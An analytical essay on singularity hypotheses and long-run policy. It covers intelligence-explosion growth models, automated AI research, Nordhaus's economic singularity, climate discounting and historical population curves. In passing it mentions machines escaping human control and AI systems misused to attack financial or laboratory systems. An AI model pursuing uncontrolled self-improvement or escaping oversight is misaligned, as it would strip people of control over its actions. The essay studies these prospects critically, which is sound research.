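# Whether a technological singularity is likely, and whether it matters for long-run policy

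## What a singularity is and why it could bear on policy for the next century

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines that improve themselves drive technical progress so fast that past trends are no longer a guide to the future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil recounts in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, that mathematicians first used the word for a value that outgrows any finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and that astrophysicists then applied it to the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

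Writers use the term for a wide range of claims. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe it as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", which is broad enough to include the industrial revolution. Nobody can put a useful probability on something defined so loosely. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, adapts a stricter test from the same book in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Under this test, someone who predicts a singularity has to name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will end in a break in human history. The main versions of the singularity differ on all three points.

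### Four versions of the claim

The intelligence explosion is the version of the singularity in which AI systems design better AI systems in ever shorter cycles. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

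Good's date was wrong, but his argument depends on how many further improvements each improvement in intelligence sets off, a number he did not supply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared the loop with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is below one, the machines get better for a while and the process dies down. The research organisation Forethought, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, has since split the loop according to what AI systems would have to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or those two and chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training a new model, whereas the production loop requires building new factories.

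Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, instead described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" (Vinge 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). He argued that humans cannot forecast what happens there because greater minds are making the decisions. His version therefore requires superhuman intelligence, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches". He thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, computer networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

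Kurzweil argues that the pace of change keeps rising because each stage of evolution, first biological and then technological, supplies the means for the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He estimates that the pace doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He uses "singularity" for the part of this curve, some time before 2050, that would look vertical to unenhanced humans, though he states that growth rates would stay finite and the curve would have no mathematical break. His claim is hard to check because progress in this sense has no agreed unit.

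The economist William Nordhaus defines an economic singularity by the growth rate of the economy, which statistical offices already measure. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he describes it as a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth caused by information technology, and dates it to when growth crosses 20% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years. World output has lately grown at about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles about every 23 years. In his model, whether growth could climb to 20% depends on how easily computing can replace labour and other inputs.

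These writers would disagree about some possible futures. If AI systems outdid every human scientist but shortages of energy, land and permits held world economic growth to 5% a year, Vinge would call it a singularity and Nordhaus would not. They would disagree again if very large numbers of machines, none of them cleverer than a competent person, pushed growth past 20%, because that would meet only Nordhaus's definition. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both computer science and economics, held a similarly mixed view in 1965, expecting computers to do anything a person can do and productivity to rise without any great acceleration. Nordhaus thinks this combination unlikely, since machines that could duplicate human workers would probably speed up growth a great deal.

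A forecaster who gives a singularity a 60% chance and another who gives it 5% may therefore agree about everything except the meaning of the word. Claims that a singularity has already arrived also depend on the definition. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His claim is at least arguable under Kurzweil's definition, but the world is far from meeting Nordhaus's.

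The strong forms of these claims also conflict with one another, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Someone who extends the trend in chip performance to 2099 has to reject Vinge's view that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. They also have to reject the strong intelligence explosion, because progress would depart from the old trend once machines did the research. Kurzweil's version would let planners extrapolate to the end of the century, whereas Vinge's implies that forecasts beyond a certain date are worth very little.

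### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the dispute depends on whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant. It grows hyperbolically when that percentage rises in proportion to the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In this table, both kinds of growth begin with a doubling that takes 20 years.

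| Size (start = 1) | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 8 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| 16 | 20 | 80 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 20 | 100 | 1.25 | 38.75 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 200 | 0.04 | 39.96 |

The infinitely many hyperbolic doubling times add up to only 40 years, so the curve reaches infinity at year 40. Exponential growth follows dx/dt = gx, while hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = ax², with the solution x = x₀T/(T − t), where T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. An exponent on x only slightly above 1 still gives a finite date, although the doubling times shrink more slowly. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) similarly finds that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical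 growth in the models it reviews.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation that predicts infinity on some date must stop describing the world by then. We can't tell from the equation whether a transformed economy or an ordinary slowdown comes next. World population is the standard cautionary example. A curve fitted in 1960 reached infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

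Exponential growth is often too slow to produce the intelligence explosion that its proponents describe. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that one doubling every two years takes twenty. Most models therefore assume faster growth. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Thorstad argues that claims this strong need equally strong evidence. This is a strong objection to Good's version but a much weaker one to Nordhaus's, which requires growth of only 20% a year. Thorstad himself treats the economic claims separately, as weaker claims that merit serious consideration.

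### Policies whose benefits come late

Long-run policy here means public decisions that cost money soon and bring benefits over many decades: carbon prices, power stations and grids, sea defences, state pensions, and the rules finance ministries use to compare future money with present money. Some of these delays have physical causes. A good share of the carbon dioxide from a coal plant stays in the air for centuries, so a government that closes the plant bears the cost now and spares people harm long after its own voters have died. Seas keep rising after air temperatures settle because deep water and ice sheets respond slowly. Pensions involve long delays by design, since a worker who joins a scheme at 25 may still be drawing on it at 90.

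A singularity within that span would change what climate spending achieves. If economic growth accelerated sharply in the 2040s, the people who live with most of this century's warming would be far richer than present plans assume, and they might have much cheaper ways to cut emissions or remove carbon from the air. That is a reason to spend less now. But the machines driving that growth could greatly increase energy demand before clean supply caught up, which is a reason to spend more. People could also lose control of the machines. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, which would leave no one to benefit from the spending.

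In 2005, Kurzweil argued that new technology would create enough wealth to answer the fear that much longer lives would bring overpopulation and exhaust the world's resources. He predicted that in the 2020s nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from inexpensive raw materials. As of 2026 no device can do this, so a government that had counted on having one by now would have planned for it too early.

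### Why environmental outcomes are unsettled

Even without a singularity, nobody can closely estimate how much harm warming will do, partly because future emissions depend on policy, population and technology. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used five main emissions scenarios in its 2021 report. Carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero around 2050 in the lowest scenario and roughly double by then in the highest.

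Uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, adds to the spread. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Across the five scenarios, its best estimates of warming for 2081–2100 run from 1.4°C to 4.4°C above the 1850–1900 level.

The damage per degree of warming is the least settled quantity. In 2022 the IPCC declined to give a range for the global economic loss because published estimates differ widely and use methods that can't be compared. A singularity could alter emissions, as well as the damage from warming, by changing how much wealth and skill people have for adapting. It would not alter climate sensitivity, which is a property of the physical climate.

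Economists combine these pieces in an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, emissions, warming and the damage from warming. The best known is DICE, which Nordhaus also built. In DICE, economic output causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys part of the output. The model then calculates the path of abatement (cutting emissions at a cost) that leaves people best off over the whole period.

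The damage function is the assumed relation between warming and lost output. In DICE, the loss rises with the square of the warming, so 4°C costs four times as much as 2°C. No modern economy has operated under warming on that scale, so the upper part of the curve is extrapolated.

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To find it, an analyst runs the model with and without the extra tonne and adds up the difference in damage, giving less weight to damage in later years. By this measure, cutting a tonne of emissions is worthwhile whenever it costs less than that figure.

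The discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits are marked down, determines how much less the later years count. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $370,000 today at 1% a year, $52,000 at 3% and $7,600 at 5%. Many economists derive the rate from Frank Ramsey's formula, r = ρ + ηg, where ρ is pure impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

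A singularity could affect climate policy through the growth term. With ρ at 0.5% and η at 1.5, growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 3.5%. Growth of 20% gives 30.5%, and at that rate a dollar of damage twenty years away counts for about half a cent today. The damage may itself grow along with the economy, so this arithmetic alone does not show that a fast-growing world should ignore its emissions.

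### Sudden and gradual depopulation

Technology and climate change could each reduce the number of people, but "depopulation" can mean two different things. Sudden depopulation is a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity within a few years. Forecasters often define it as the death of at least 10% of people within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The technological causes usually proposed are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI systems outside human control.

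A population shrinks gradually, without any catastrophe, when births stay below replacement (roughly 2.1 children per woman) for generations. At a steady 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71% the size of the one before it, and the great-grandchildren's generation is a little over a third the size of the original.

Population decline from falling birth rates differs from decline caused by a sudden catastrophe in timing as well as cause. Falling birth rates hardly change the number of adults in 2045, because nearly all of those adults are already alive. Lower birth rates therefore do little to reduce emissions in the decades when cuts are most urgent, but they do strain pensions by leaving fewer workers for each retired person. A sudden catastrophe would affect emissions, pensions and everything else at once. A forecast of a smaller population in 2100 is therefore of little use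 for policy until the forecaster specifies the kind of decline.

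## Growth theory: the conditions under which progress would run away

Self-improvement runs away only if each advance brings the next one sooner. Economists had an equation for this before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones, a growth economist, introduced it in 1995 to describe how an economy produces ideas:

dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but economists usually expect less than that because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. They speed it up when φ is positive. When φ is negative, each new idea takes more effort to find because people have already found the easy ones.

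If the number of researchers is fixed and φ is below 1, growth slows. At φ = 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples. When φ is below 1, technology can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too.

AI could remove that limit. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI systems. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^(φ+λ), where k is a constant. Growth is hyperbolic if φ + λ is above 1, but keeps slowing if the sum is below 1, even with all research automated. In this table the first doubling always takes one year.

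| φ + λ | Years for second doubling | Years for tenth doubling | Years for all ten (a 1,024-fold rise) | Years until the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 | 20.2 | never |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

If the first doubling takes one year, then at 1.2 each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. At 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. The first three doublings take 2.6 years at 1.2 and 3.5 years at 0.8, so an observer with noisy data could easily mistake one path for the other early on.

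In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) state the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/(1 − φ), which they call the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates when it is above 1.

### What the equation assumes about AI researchers

Setting R in proportion to A is a large assumption. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that A in these models usually stands for computational efficiency. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of a system that is no cleverer than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, because the machines could also work on raising their own intelligence.

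But more capable machines do not automatically satisfy the condition. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), efficiency gains act like growth in the population of AI researchers. Without them that population is fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed population can't sustain even exponential growth. Chan and colleagues show that capability gains can also satisfy the condition, but only by assuming that a system twice as capable counts as twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable. A thousand mediocre researchers might never do the work of one excellent one, in which case the assumption understates what capability adds.

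In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a more general condition that leaves this exchange rate open. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum of two terms is above 1. The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, which is φ again. The second is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, multiplied by the effect of AI capability on research. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Any of these elasticities can fall as people, data or computing become scarce, so an acceleration can begin and then stop. By their rough calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

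The pace of progress also depends on more than the exponents, because AI could greatly enlarge the research workforce when it takes over research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model this initial speed-up separately in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

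Suppose research effort rises a thousandfold, with λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.3. Their sum is 0.8, so progress can't run away. But the jump makes progress about 32 times faster at first, and the ten doublings that take 20 years in the table take under eight months. This could be as disruptive for the people living through it as a true runaway. The calculation assumes that the new researchers have all the computing they need for experiments, which is far from certain.

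Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, which weakens the case for a literal singularity. For example, if dA/dt equals A·log(A), the growth rate rises forever, but A is finite on every date. Growth can reach infinity on some date only if the time from one AI system to its successor shrinks towards zero. Training runs for leading systems can now take three months or more. If developers could never shorten them, each line of systems would go through at most four generations a year, however large the improvement in each.

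This limit matters less for policy than it might seem. In the 1.2 row of the table, each of the first ten doublings takes longer than three months, and together they improve technology a thousandfold. A three-month floor would prevent technology from reaching infinity but would not affect that thousandfold improvement.

### Nordhaus's model: can computing replace everything else?

Nordhaus gets accelerating growth without any feedback from AI to research. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software). Labour is fixed or grows slowly, while information capital becomes more productive at a constant rapid rate, which he assumes rather than explains. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

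A simple case shows why the value 1 is so important. Suppose computing and labour start with equal weight in production, and labour stays fixed. The table shows the factor by which output grows when effective computing rises a thousandfold or a millionfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the computing | Output with 1,000,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
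| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1.25 | 96 | 42,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is 0.5, labour soon limits output, and even unlimited computing could at most double it. If the elasticity is above 1, firms can keep replacing labour with computing, and computing's share of income approaches 100%. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital. Each unit of that capital also improves every year, so the growth rate keeps rising.

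In a draft of January 2017, Nordhaus simulated this with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Labour's share of income became tiny, but total income grew so fast that wages still rose, and by year 80 they were growing at 200% a year. Slower improvement in capital greatly delays the take-off.

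Output in this simulation never reaches infinity. Its growth rate rises exponentially, so it is one of the curves that Ord describes as faster than exponential but without a vertical asymptote. An economy on Nordhaus's path would look ordinary for decades, so steady growth today does not rule out such a path.

Consumers could in principle cause a milder acceleration by spending a growing share of their income on goods whose prices are falling fast. But Nordhaus shows that this can raise consumption growth no higher than the growth rate of the fastest-improving sector, so unbounded growth has to come from production.

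The earlier estimates he reviewed put the elasticity between capital and labour close to 1 but do not establish whether it is above or below 1. He concluded from his other tests on American data that a singularity was not near. Even a precise estimate from the past would have limited value here, because it would measure how easily firms replaced workers with machines that could not reason. Machines that can reason might replace workers far more easily.

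### Weak links

Automation proceeds task by task, which a single elasticity for the whole economy hides. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, divides production into tasks that machines take over one after another. Tasks that resist automation can hold back growth however good the machines become at everything else. Growth can still explode in the model if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

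Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a version of this model and fitted it to American data. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within any one task. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution is below 1, so every task is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. For instance, a drug company with unlimited computing power for chemistry would still have to wait for patients to complete a trial.

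In the historical half of their paper, they find that the gains from automation came mostly from moving more tasks from people to machines. Over several decades and across the sectors they studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did at the same tasks. But if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even with all the improvements in the machines.

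Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up the production of ideas, which speeds up further automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

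The difference between those results gives a fair idea of how much depends on the calibration. The calibration is also fragile because the economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. An earlier abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), put the yearly gap between machines and workers at 5 points or more rather than 3. The March 2026 version still carries a warning that the numbers may change.

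Weak links limit output, but the limit can be high. If people did every task in an economy and machines then took over nine-tenths of the tasks at no cost, all the workers could move to the remaining tenth. Output would rise tenfold even if no task could make up for any other, because each remaining task would have ten times as many workers. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, it would rise a hundredfold. The actual gain would be smaller, because workers can't move so freely and machines cost money. Still, weak links are a much stronger reason to doubt infinite output than to doubt very fast growth for a decade or two.

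Many economists nevertheless expect the remaining tasks to hold growth down for a long time. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) uses this expectation to explain most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the much larger effects that AI companies expect. But economists who study automation task by task disagree even about the next ten years. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points.

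Nobody has measured which tasks will resist automation or for how long. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers forward, since damage to one essential link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI system that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A country could therefore face the risks of advanced AI well before it gained the wealth.

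### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, though he does not say this is impossible.

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting that progress would run away is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, the American drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, it approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but only because companies put far more labour and capital into research. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the researcher.

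He is right that this would hold for machines as well as people, but it does not settle whether progress would run away, because the idea-production equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the chip example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor counts, which would put r near 5. That figure makes the software case look stronger than it is, because it counts spending on equipment as well as on people. But it shows that research productivity can fall steeply in a field where r is well above 1.

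Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the runaway argument. If one-tenth of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Thorstad thinks some part of AI research, such as building factories or generating power, will probably be hard to speed up. A tenfold limit would rule out the intelligence explosion he has in mind. But AI companies could still do a decade's research in a year, so the limit is much less reassuring for governments than for someone asking only whether a singularity will happen.

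Progress in computing also faces physical limits. The smallest transistors were already only about ten times the width of a typical atom, and they need a great deal of power but must not overheat. Nordhaus is less worried about resources. He calculates that the energy needed per computation has fallen roughly ten-trillionfold since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and he expects further savings. Both views could be right, since a limit that will eventually stop progress may still be very far away.

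Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This argument depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The argument also does not apply to a labour explosion, in which better software produces more AI researchers of the same quality. But Thorstad's broader complaint still holds, that people who predict a thousandfold rise in intelligence should be able to specify which quantity rises that much.

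Thorstad also examines two philosophers' arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argues that Alan Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that an example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computer.

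Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence will rise quickly if people, and later machines, put a lot of effort into design while further improvement remains easy. According to Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom bases this partly on the claim that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. In fact, the effort had grown enormously.

### The case for an explosion in software alone

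In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give the most direct reply to the argument that new ideas get harder to find. They accept that research has diminishing returns and ask whether a growing population of AI systems doing research would outpace them. From evidence on how research effort has improved AI algorithms, they conclude that it could, even without more computer chips. Their argument therefore avoids Thorstad's examples of slow factories and scarce materials.

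Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, quantify the argument using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and φ is about −0.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

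This result is less certain than its precision suggests. The 90% intervals for r are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with progress that fades out. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding computing power very quickly. If some of the apparent software progress depended on that extra computing, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, the estimates may be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

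The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas growth economists normally take λ to be no higher than 1. If the ratio r is right but λ is really 1, progress still accelerates, but it takes about 23 months rather than 17 to become ten times faster. More importantly, software has to improve almost 4,000-fold to reach that speed, instead of about 360-fold. Nobody knows whether software on fixed chips can improve that much, which is why Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to its limits as a separate quantity.

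A shortage of computing power for experiments may be an even larger obstacle. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million new researchers sharing the existing chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu which suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they let developers train larger systems, which then need larger experiments. But if small experiments can show what will work at large scale, the obstacle mostly disappears. Researchers already extrapolate from small systems to large ones, though they don't know how far they can extrapolate.

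Eth and Davidson also recognise that training a system from scratch takes months, and they find possible workarounds, such as continuing to improve an existing system after its main training, or making training more efficient so that reaching a given level takes less time. Both are plausible, but showing that a workaround exists does not show that it would work for long enough to produce an explosion.

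Readers of Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over much the same issue in the comments. One objected that standard growth models produce hyperbolic growth, even with strong diminishing returns, once AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. A defender of Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive and had only asked for arguments strong enough to outweigh all his reasons for doubt. Thorstad's narrower point is well supported, since the software argument does not establish that machines will become vastly more intelligent than people. But the argument gives a specific mechanism and some evidence for a large acceleration in AI research, which the older philosophical arguments lacked.

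### From the laboratory to the economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that economic growth would lag behind an explosion in AI research. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and their adoption, and argue that people and institutions can change only so fast. Electricity, one of their examples, had little visible effect on productivity for almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

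An early reader of Nordhaus's paper raised the same objection. Nordhaus answered that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas AI could replace the intelligence behind it. If an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, each pilot's productivity doubles, but if it needs none, output per pilot has no limit. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect eventually, but not a quick one. An airline with a perfect automatic pilot would still need regulators to approve it and passengers to trust it.

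Slow diffusion is therefore a strong objection to a near-term economic singularity but a weak one to a software explosion, because an AI company can use a new system in its own research almost as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or airlines to adopt it. Cunningham and colleagues add that systems could improve rapidly at AI research without improving much at the wider range of tasks the economy needs.

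The two processes interact again when AI companies need more chips, power stations and money than they have. Faster economic growth would help to pay for these, and slow adoption would delay them. If AI systems also helped firms to reorganise, the lag might be much shorter than it was for electricity, but there is no good estimate yet of how much shorter.

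## Historical series: population, output and productivity

The best-known attempt to find a singularity in historical data is a paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in the journal *Science* in 1960. They took 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years and fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They reasoned, as IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts, that people can communicate and cooperate, so human numbers could grow faster than exponentially. Their formula was

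N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost a simple hyperbola. The exact day was a joke, as Yakovenko notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was only 5.5 years either way. The table sets the formula beside the actual population.

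| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

This forecast was good for about thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, and population began to fall behind the predicted path only around 1993. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

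The margin of 5.5 years described how far the old population estimates scattered around the curve. The forecast failed because people started to behave differently, and the margin did not include that possibility.

### Why more output stopped meaning more people

Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why population might have followed a hyperbola for so long. Before modern times, better technology mostly kept more people alive instead of making them richer, so population rose with technology. More people also had more ideas. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, then population's growth rate is also proportional to population. This gives dN/dt = kN², whose solution is a hyperbola.

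Kremer also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the larger regions had more advanced technology and denser populations, as his theory predicts. Four regions make a very small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as in size. Still, the comparison supports the mechanism better than a close fit to rough estimates of ancient populations does.

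The feedback broke when births fell as incomes rose. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, attributes the population boom to medicine, hygiene and better food supplies, which let more children survive, and notes that parents were not having more babies than before. As child survival improved, families chose to have fewer children, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Population growth peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the *Science* paper came out, and the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. Demographers call this change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Extra output then raised income per person instead of population.

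Biological limits would soon afterwards have stopped population from following the curve anyway. By 2010 the formula required population to grow by almost 6% a year, and few countries have ever had birth rates that high, even before subtracting deaths.

The idea-production equation from growth theory shows how much it matters that population no longer grows with technology. Consider an example in which doubling technology lets the land feed four times as many people, a fixed share of them do research, λ is 1, and φ is −0.5, which means new ideas get much harder to find. While population keeps up with technology, each doubling of technology raises its growth rate by about 41%. If population stops growing, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 65%. The same diminishing returns are therefore consistent with thousands of years of acceleration followed by a slowdown.

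Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reconciles two facts that seem to conflict. World output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Growth in those economies did not slow partly because they kept moving more people into research, which they cannot do forever.

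### Refitting the curve to population and carbon dioxide

Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the hyperbola to population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that it fits only from about 1700 onward, and that the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. Population grew much more slowly before 1700, and the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled around that time. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale burning of fossil fuels.

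Yakovenko's result undermines the idea that one growth law held for two millennia. His curve for the period before 1700 also reaches infinity, but in the year 3130, and it implies a population of only about 0.8 billion today. A forecaster who trusted it would have missed the upward break around 1700, just as von Foerster and his colleagues missed the downward one. The singular year is uncertain even with good data. Yakovenko describes earlier work in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three gave reasonable fits to the data up to 2000.

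Since population can't become infinite, Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The peak comes from his choice of curve, not from the data. The curve is nearly symmetrical around the singular year, so any slowdown before 2030 implies a matching decline after it. World population is already about 8.3 billion, slightly above the predicted maximum, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. His equation also implies that population would shrink by about 1.6% a year in 2062. About 0.8% of people now die each year, so that would require very few births and a much higher death rate. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two later, but the United Nations expects it in the 2080s.

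Yakovenko then compares population with carbon dioxide in the air. Between 1700 and 2000, each additional billion people coincided with a rise of about 17.7 parts per million, so carbon dioxide also followed a hyperbola. Half of the increase since 1700 came after 1987. He predicts that the yearly increase will peak at 2.9 parts per million in 2030 and halve by 2070, while the total keeps rising.

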